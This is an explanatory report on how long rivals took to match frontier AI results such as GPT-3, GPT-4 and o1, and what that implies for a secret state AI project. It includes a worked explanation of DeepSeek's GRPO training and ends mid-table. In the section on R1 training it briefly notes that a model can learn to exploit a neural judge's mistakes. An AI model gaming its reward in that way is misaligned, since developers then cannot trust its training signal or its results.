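# How Long Rivals Take to Match Frontier AI Results, and How Long a State Project Could Keep an Algorithm Secret

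## What a replication lag measures and why a secret project would care

When one AI developer reaches a new level of capability, its rivals usually match it some time later, and this delay is called the replication lag. Researchers can roughly estimate the lag for well-known cases such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Those estimates bear on the policy question of how long a government project would benefit if it found a better way to train AI models and kept it secret, which is hard to test directly.

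Proposals for a state project, meaning a government-led effort to build the most advanced AI in secret, tend to assume that the project could keep its algorithms secret long enough to matter. Vetting staff, guarding buildings and withholding research are expensive, and a lasting lead in technique is a large part of the reason for doing them. If rivals would find the same techniques within months anyway, the secrecy is worth much less.

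### How developers build a frontier model

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date. Reaching the frontier takes data, training compute (the arithmetic operations used in training), and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into a working model).

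The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed it through a neural network, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model. One important technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Finally, the developer adds supporting software and deploys the system, either to the public or only to its own staff. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of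 dollars.

Rivals can differ at any of these stages, and two models with nearly the same base can differ widely in capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw base model compresses text (lower is better). This measure does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the figures behind Kaplan's charts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The main difference was that OpenAI had trained o1 as a "reasoning model", which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate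 text before answering.

How much of a developer's lead comes from better methods, and how much from more compute? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log(c) + δ + ν + ε

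Here y is a model's score, c is its training compute, δ is the progress that all developers share in a given period, ν is a developer's own constant advantage, and ε is whatever remains. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Taken at face value, these results are discouraging for a project that relies on secret methods, since compute would largely determine which developer leads.

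The result may not carry over to late 2026. The equation assumes that a developer's edge is constant, so if a valuable trick gave a firm an advantage for only eight months, much of the benefit would be counted in the residual, ε, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. The residual accounts for 32–47% of the variation, depending on the sample. The latest frontier model in their study is GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on Anthropic's index, below o1. On 机器之心's account, Kaplan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about recent years, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan works for the company that makes these models, relies on data that outsiders mostly cannot see, and still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research.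 But this evidence is more recent, and it suggests that a good secret could now be worth more than the regression implies.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have given the most careful definition of the thing a state project would be trying to keep. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. They sort them by the stage at which they apply:

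- Pre-training insights include new network designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.
- Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work, for example by storing its weights at lower numerical precision.

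The definition excludes chips, raw datasets, model weights and anything already public. A thief who copies a weights file can run the model immediately, while one who learns an insight has nothing to run but can apply it to every model trained afterwards.

Insights also differ in how visible they are from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the reasoning model as an example of a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product. A state project would presumably have the best chance of keeping the second kind secret, but most of the well-documented lags are for results that everyone could see.

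### Three meanings of matching

People mean different things when they say a rival has "matched" a result. The rival's model may score as well on the same tests. The rival may have learned what the leader did from a paper, a former employee or some other source, and then reproduced the method. Or it may have discovered the method independently.

Equal scores are the easiest match to observe, but the weakest evidence about whether a rival has the secret. The rival might have used more compute, a different technique, or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), or it might have waited until the same result took less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the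 requirement falls 16- to 60-fold a year for capability levels that somebody has already reached, with post-training included. The estimates differ partly because the higher one follows only the models that set a new record for low compute at a given level.

Suppose a secret method cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of four. Ordinary progress elsewhere would make up that factor in about nine months at Epoch AI's rate, or four to six months at MIRI's rates. A rival would then have equal scores on an equal budget, but might still not know what the secret method was. The secret could still be useful to the leader, who could keep combining it with the same general progress and stay ahead.

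A lag in scores can also be longer than the time the secret lasted. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. A rival that obtains the recipe in January but has to wait until December for enough chips will show a lag of at least eleven months, even though it had the secret from the start. So a lag in scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how long a secret lasted.

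Independent discovery is the hardest of these to establish, because a published result gives rivals a clue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. A passage quoted in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* attributes the identifiable gains to human research and withholds the details of the advance as "research-sensitive". Every rival therefore knew there was something to find. If a rival later reached the same scores, outsiders would have had no good way to tell whether it had found the same advance.

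### Three dates, and the lags they produce

Measuring a lag also requires a start and an end. The lag can start when the leader makes the discovery internally or when it releases a model to the public, and it ends when the rival matches the result, in whichever sense of "match" is being used. The choice can change the measured lag a lot, as an invented example shows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January, year 1 | Developer A finds a better training method |
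| April, year 1 | A releases a model that uses the method |
| August, year 1 | Developer B releases a model with equal scores, built another way |
| March, year 2 | B works out A's method and starts to use it |

B matches A's scores 4 months after A's release and 7 months after A's discovery. B starts using the method itself 11 months after the release and 14 months after the discovery. All four are correct measures of the lag. A customer choosing between the two products cares about the 4-month lag. The 14-month lag is the most relevant to a secret project, because it covers the whole period in which only A had the method. Public records will usually yield the 4-month lag, because A's discovery in January and B's first use of the method in March both happen in private.

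The gap between internal and public dates can be substantial. According to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic deployed an early version of that model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared. The underlying research must have come earlier still. Anthropic did not make the model generally available even when the card appeared, so "public release" could mean more than one date. The charts that 机器之心 describes include an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 that scored 181.8, while the company's best public model in early December was still Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. Anyone dating Anthropic's progress from its releases would have been at least two months behind. The rival's date has the same problem, since B may have had a matching model for some time before August.

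The example is also hard to apply to a state project because A's release in April helped B. It showed B that the result was possible and perhaps gave B a model to query and learn from. A project that released nothing would withhold both kinds of help and might keep its method secret for longer than 14 months, though it might not if B's own research was heading for the same method anyway.

### How a secret loses its value

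Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight gives its holder an advantage over others. That advantage can end through supersession, when something better makes the insight irrelevant, or through independent discovery by another party. They say that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks while others might stay uniquely valuable for years, but they give no measurements.

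Leakage, through theft, departing staff or careless talk, is a third way to lose a secret. RAND treats it as a security matter, separate from shelf life. It makes sense for the holder to count all three ways together, because the exclusive advantage ends with whichever comes first.

This limits what secrecy can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the average wait would be 24 months for supersession, 24 for independent discovery and 12 for a leak, each with a constant chance per month and independent of the others. The secret would then last 6 months on average. Perfect security would remove the leak and raise the average to 12 months, but rivals' own research would still end the advantage. The three are certainly not fully independent, since a partial leak can speed up rediscovery. Supersession is also usually a gradual loss of value with no single date.

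### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has a dataset of secret AI methods showing when each was found and when it stopped being useful. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusual access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions show that Anthropic believes it has secrets worth keeping, but nobody else can work out from them how old those secrets are.

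The available evidence is less direct. Case histories measure how long rivals took to match landmark results such as GPT-4 and o1, which were clearly ahead of everything else when they appeared. They generally measure from one public release to another. Capability indexes cover many models, so their estimates depend less on any single case, but they still compare only scores. Government evaluations and held-out tests, whose questions are not public, guard against developers tuning a model to the test. Passing such a test shows that a rival has a capable model, but the rival may have built it with a method entirely its own.

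Evidence on how rivals caught up, whether through publications, model outputs, staff moves or known thefts, bears more directly on the secrets themselves. But it is biased in a way that is hard to correct, because a secret that nobody outside ever learned about leaves no record to count. Histories of secret algorithms and weapon designs inside states can sometimes supply the missing dates once governments open their files. By then the cases are old, and the technologies may have been much easier or harder to rediscover than a training method is today.

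## How long it took to match GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are two well-documented cases of one developer moving clearly ahead of the rest. Each time, a rival had a better model within about a year, while Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) took longer. OpenAI published most of what it knew about training GPT-3 and almost nothing about training GPT-4, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much withholding a method slows rivals down. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 also took nearly 70 times as much training compute, which alone would have held many rivals back.

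### The spread of GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper at the end of May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. The paper described the design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through its own service.

The main source on what rivals did next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) by Ben Cottier, who spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* describes the method. Cottier searched a public database of AI models for language models trained with more than 10²³ operations, asked people in the field about any others, and went through a list of recent Chinese models. Cottier studied nine models in detail. Seven, including GPT-3, met Cottier's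 definition of "GPT-3-like", and two were apparently failed attempts to build such a model.

Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense network trained to predict text, using at least 10²³ operations and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. "Dense" means that the whole network works on every input, which excludes designs that use only some parts at a time. The compute threshold is a proxy for capability, and Cottier concedes that it is a flawed one because a developer can waste any amount of compute. Cottier also compared capabilities more directly where possible. He defines "replication" more strictly, as training an identical design from scratch and coming within 2% of the original's benchmark performance.

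The table gives Cottier's dates for five of the models, with lags counted from the GPT-3 paper.

| Model and developer | Training finished (estimate) | First described in public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 (7 months) | December 2021 (18 months) | Better |
| Yuan 1.0, Inspur (China) | July 2021 (14 months) | October 2021 (16–17 months) | Probably about as good, in Chinese |
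| PaLM, Google Research | November 2021 (18 months) | April 2022 (22 months) | Much better |
| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 (20 months) | May 2022 (23 months) | About 2% worse |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University (China) | By August 2022 | August 2022 (26 months) | Probably better |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but did not announce it for about another year. The lag between the two publications was 18 months. OpenAI had also held its result back, and Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper could have come out four months earlier. The lag from when OpenAI could have published to when DeepMind finished training was therefore about 11 months.

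The dates for Chinese models are less certain. Cottier rated Yuan 1.0 as similar to GPT-3 because it used a similar amount of compute, but the two models worked mainly in different languages. The evidence for GLM-130B is stronger because its developers reported higher accuracy than GPT-3 on three benchmarks, although they had an incentive to pick favourable ones. The first Chinese match therefore came between 14 and 26 months after GPT-3, depending on how much evidence one requires.

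The date when an open-weight model matched GPT-3 also depends on what counts as a match and as open. Meta built OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3, and it only just met the 2% standard, on 14 benchmarks. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands could get approval. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that nobody had released a model that was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download immediately. By that test, the lag was already more than 29 months.

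### Why some developers took longer

For most developers the main obstacle was the cost of compute. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs (90% confidence interval $15 million to $130 million). Two years later, Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times more efficient, so a developer could make up for having less money by waiting.

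Engineering skill came next, though developers could partly substitute money for it. Cottier estimates that in 2022 a team with a compute budget of $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories to match GPT-3. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined full-time experience in training large models could have done it, because the budget would have covered their mistakes. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, had neither budget. It received free computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. The project's lead developer thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the compute.

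Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, so neither obstacle explains their delay. According to Cottier, they were slow because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. DeepMind paid more attention to scaling than Google did, and finished its model 11 months sooner. One of the Gopher researchers told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

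Secrecy had little to do with any of these delays. Cottier did not find algorithmic insights to be a significant bottleneck, because most of them were public. The details OpenAI published saved rivals some work, but not much. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities helped more, and Rethink Priorities ranks it as the factor that sped up rivals most. A state project that hid its methods but publicized its results could therefore still speed up its rivals.

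Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it after six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is probably the closest thing in the GPT-3 case to an estimate of how long a secret would last. But the six-month figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Cottier also guesses that GPT-3's release sped up DeepMind's work by six months. If so, DeepMind would have needed about 13 months without it, and no other developer was close. Working out the scaling laws would have taken less time than training a model based on them, which may explain some of the difference. The wide interval seems safer to rely on than the six-month figure.

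### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Cottier had predicted a few months earlier, with 70% confidence, that the top developers would publish less, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 fit this prediction. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's design and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Outsiders have had to estimate even basic quantities such as the training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

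A rival therefore had to work out for itself how large a network to build, what data to train it on, how to keep such a large training run stable across thousands of chips, and how to refine the result afterwards. But the general approach was public. OpenAI's report confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer (the standard network design for language models) trained to predict text and then refined with human feedback. It also disclosed that OpenAI had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs. Anyone could pay to use the model, so rivals could see that the approach had worked.

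### Dating the matches for GPT-4

The dates below are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's analysis of how long each leading model stayed in first place, a lead ends as soon as another model scores higher. To measure the gap between American and Chinese models, Epoch AI uses a looser rule that counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Times in the last column start from August 2022, when OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4, about seven months before releasing it.

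| Match | Model and date | Rule | Lag from release | Lag from end of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American rival | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 29 February 2024 | Higher score | 352 days | About 19 months |
| First Chinese model, also first open-weight model | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek), 7 May 2024 | Within one point | 14 months | About 21 months |
| First open-weight model | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 23 July 2024 | Higher score | 16 months | About 23 months |
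| First Chinese model | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba), 19 September 2024 | Higher score | 18 months | About 25 months |

Epoch AI dates the first Chinese match to May 2024 without naming the model, but its scores suggest it was DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.54 against 125.76 for the original GPT-4, so it counts as a match only under the one-point rule. Under the stricter rule, the first Chinese match appears to be Qwen2.5-72B, four months later. The confidence intervals are wide (118.6 to 130.4 for GPT-4) and overlap almost completely, so the scores can't establish which model matched GPT-4 first. Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, if extended to GPT-4, would also exclude DeepSeek-V2 because it is a sparse model, which uses only part of its network on each input.

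The date of the first American match can also vary slightly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024), dates Claude 3 Opus to 4 March, when Anthropic announced it, which makes the lag 356 days. He counted four models from four companies as near or above GPT-4, based on benchmarks and the impressions of experienced users. The earliest was Google's Gemini 1.5, announced on 15 February 2024, 338 days after GPT-4. Epoch AI dates the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro it scored to late May, so the index cannot be used to confirm the February date.

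OpenAI kept updating GPT-4, and the lags are much shorter if a later version is the target. GPT-4 Turbo, the April 2024 version, scored 127.24. On the higher-score rule, Google passed it after about six weeks, Meta after three and a half months and Alibaba after a little over five months. On the one-point rule there was no lag, because Claude 3 Opus was already out with a score of 126.57. GPT-4 Turbo was a modest improvement on a year-old model, and rivals had been working towards that level the whole time, so these short lags do not show that rivals had become much faster at copying OpenAI.

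The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.73 in Epoch AI's data, four points below the original. Claude Instant, Anthropic's small and cheap model, came out 57 days later and scored 121.11, so by the one-point rule Anthropic had matched GPT-4 by August 2023. Hardly anyone who used both models would have agreed. The scores for 2023 models are too noisy to support such a fine distinction, and the original GPT-4 is the more sensible target because it was clearly ahead when it came out.

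The seven months between pre-training and release matter more for a state project than any of these adjustments. OpenAI could have used GPT-4 internally, and built on what it had learned, throughout that time. But the last column of the table somewhat overstates the gap in private knowledge, because it runs from when OpenAI finished pre-training to when a rival released its model. Anthropic must also have finished Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it. The lag between the finished models was still about a year if Anthropic spent as long on testing as OpenAI did, and nearly 17 months if it spent two months.

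### A lasting secret or a late start

GPT-4 may have stayed ahead for a year because OpenAI kept secret something its rivals didn't know, which would be encouraging for a state project trying to keep an algorithm secret. Or the rivals may have known roughly what to do but started late and did not yet have enough chips or money.

Compute estimates favour the late start as an explanation. Epoch AI's data put Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) at about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B (September 2023) at 3.8 × 10²⁴. Both are less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, although the Claude 2 figure is speculative. When Meta passed GPT-4 with an open-weight model, it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as OpenAI had used. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives Claude 3 Opus 1.6 × 10²⁵, which fits the pattern, but this figure was inferred from the model's benchmark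 scores, so using it to explain those scores would be circular. However, the same dataset also describes the model as "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4".

The timing also suggests that GPT-4 did not depend on one well-kept trick. Willison's four contenders came from Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection between 15 February and 7 March 2024, and four companies would be unlikely to discover such a trick separately within three weeks of each other. A shared cause is more plausible, such as money that arrived after ChatGPT's success in late 2022 and chips that arrived some months later. A leak that reached all four at about the same time would also explain the cluster, but there is no sign of one in this evidence.

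Chips and money do not explain everything, though. Falcon-180B was trained with nearly five times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2-70B and still scored slightly lower, so know-how clearly mattered. Google's delay is harder to explain. By 2022 it had trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than almost anyone else had used, and it had its own chips and plenty of money, yet it took until February 2024 to offer something comparable to GPT-4. Google may have been slow to commit, as it had been after GPT-3, or it may have lacked some of OpenAI's technique. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

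DeepSeek-V2 shows how little a secret might have been worth by the spring of 2024, even if OpenAI had one. It reached GPT-4's level with about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the original compute. At Epoch AI's general rate of a sixfold fall each year, ordinary progress over the 21 months from the end of GPT-4's pre-training to DeepSeek-V2 would cut the compute requirement by a factor of

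6^(21/12) ≈ 23.

DeepSeek therefore needed only the normal rate of improvement. Any efficiency advantage OpenAI had in August 2022 was gone by May 2024, at least for reaching that level.

Rivals' late start seems to explain more of the year they took to match GPT-4 than a lasting secret does. OpenAI's silence probably added to the delay, since every rival had to solve the engineering problems for itself, but it is hard to say whether it added one month or six. GPT-3 provides weak evidence for this. OpenAI had published its recipe, and the fastest rival still needed seven months to finish a better model and 18 to describe one in public. Measured between public releases, rivals matched GPT-4 sooner than GPT-3, despite the secrecy. Far more companies were trying in 2023, with far more money, and this seems to have outweighed the loss of published detail.

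If the lag came mostly from scale, a project launched now should not get the same lead. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs each month. A state project could recreate the lag only by training at a scale that today's rivals cannot reach, and its lead would then come from its chips rather than from keeping an algorithm secret.

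### Leads since GPT-4

No model since GPT-4 has stayed ahead for as long. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in first place. The longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Leads became much shorter once several developers could train on a similar scale, which fits the view that GPT-4 benefited from rivals who were not ready. Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, which by itself shortens leads.

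Tiny differences can change the count because Epoch AI treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.48 against 150.00. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The rule can also prolong a lead. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, still led when the data ended in June, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was only 0.29 points behind. Under the one-point rule, Anthropic had caught up in 47 days.

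A larger problem with reading these figures as replication lags is that they track how long each model led, when the relevant lead is the developer's. GPT-5 lost its lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, so that figure doesn't measure how fast a rival caught up. Likewise, o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI replaced it with o1. Together, o1-mini and o1 kept OpenAI in first place for 194 consecutive days, about twice the longest single-model lead in the analysis after GPT-4's.

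## How long it took to match OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning results

The lags for GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly reflect how long rivals took to find enough money and chips. OpenAI's o1 is a better test of how long a method stays exclusive, because most of its improvement came from a new training method rather than a stronger base model. DeepSeek had a model that beat an early version of o1 at competition mathematics 69 days after OpenAI released that version. But OpenAI had probably been working privately on the method for about ten months by then. DeepSeek also didn't match the full o1 on a broad index until May 2025.

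### From Q* to o1

The first public sign of the method was a rumour that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery, which Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) says that the project was called Q* and had produced a system that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023), a source told another outlet that the board never received the letter. There is better evidence for the project itself, since one of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's chief technology officer had acknowledged it in a memo to staff.

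On 16 November 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in San Francisco that he had been present at four major advances in OpenAI's history, and that "the most recent time was just in the last couple of weeks". Hetzner thinks he may have meant Q*, which would date the discovery to around early November 2023.

OpenAI released two early versions of o1, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the full o1 to 17 December, while Brain Drip's *OpenAI o1* gives 5 December, when ChatGPT subscribers got it. Any lag measured from the full o1 is 12 days longer if the earlier date is used.

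OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, disclosed the general idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. The model learned to break problems into steps, notice its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. Two charts showed its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o got 9% of the problems right, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%.

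OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the training problems, the amount of compute or how it decided which reasoning to reward. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the raw text, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited thoughts. But the announcement included o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems, so rivals could see what the trained behaviour looked like. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk three OpenAI researchers gave in October 2024, described the approach in similarly general terms.

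Parts of the idea were already familiar. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described o1 as an extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick researchers published in May 2022. The new part was training a model to do this well at large scale.

### The first followers

At least four developers offered or announced reasoning models of their own within about four months.

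| Date | Model and developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders could use at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, DeepSeek | 69 | A free chat service that showed the reasoning |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba | About 77 | Downloadable weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google | 98 | An experimental service |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | 130 | Weights, a service and a detailed paper |
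| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, Moonshot (China) | 130 | No public model |

DeepSeek (2024) advertised R1-Lite-Preview as performing at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek reported 52.5% for R1-Lite-Preview and 44.6% for o1-preview on AIME, and 91.6% and 85.5% on MATH. One early user, in the discussion thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, found the two models equally good at school competition problems, the kind that DeepSeek's training targeted, but thought R1-Lite was noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

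Moonshot's claim is harder to assess. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* called k1.5 the first model from outside OpenAI to match the full o1, but The Decoder reported that Moonshot had not yet made it available. Longport describes two earlier models in the same series, a mathematics model from November 2024 and a December model that could reason about images. Moonshot had therefore been producing reasoning models for about two months before k1.5.

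### How DeepSeek trained R1

Much more is known about R1 because DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. They first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with no human-written examples of reasoning.

The training problems had answers that a computer could check. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

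The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes in the model is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ, its "advantage", is the number of standard deviations by which that reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only the first is correct. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, so the rewards are effectively 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

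If three of the four answers were correct, each correct one would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four answers were correct or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing about which answers to prefer, so the most useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

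The algorithm then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is how likely the adjusted model is to write answer i, divided by how likely the model was to write it before the adjustment. The "clip" keeps this ratio within limits in the gain calculation. With ε = 0.2, making the correct answer in the first example 50% more likely would count as 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08 instead of 1.5 × 1.73 ≈ 2.60, so increasing its probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the gain. The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

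An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does not need this second network because it compares the model's answers with each other.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not shown it how to check its work. But the data used to train the base model, before reinforcement learning, contained many mathematical texts and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it probably included plenty of reasoning.

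R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues trained the final model, R1, in four further stages:

1. They collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the base model to imitate them. AIME accuracy after this stage was 59.0%.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Accuracy rose to 74.0%.
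3. They had this model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of other tasks such as writing, and trained the base model on the combined set. Accuracy rose to 78.1%.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning, partly using models of human preferences as judges, produced R1. Accuracy was 79.8%.

The four stages added only about two percentage points to R1-Zero's AIME score and mainly made the model pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%.

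The reinforcement learning was short and cheap. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. DeepSeek puts the total at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, but this leaves out the base model and the earlier experiments. Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute, about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, imply that post-training used a larger share than DeepSeek's figures suggest, but still added less than a fifth to V3's compute. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so for a developer that already had a good base model, the method improved results far more than a modest increase in scale would have.

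### Six answers to how long the lag was

The lag for o1 depends on which version of o1 is used and on whether the test is competition mathematics or a broad index. Epoch AI revises its scores over time, so the table uses a single version of the ECI, which is later than the one used for the GPT-4 comparison. As before, a rival matches a model if it scores higher or at most one point lower.

| Target | Rule | First match | Lag |
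|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (136.6), 12 September 2024 | Any rival scores higher | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7), 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
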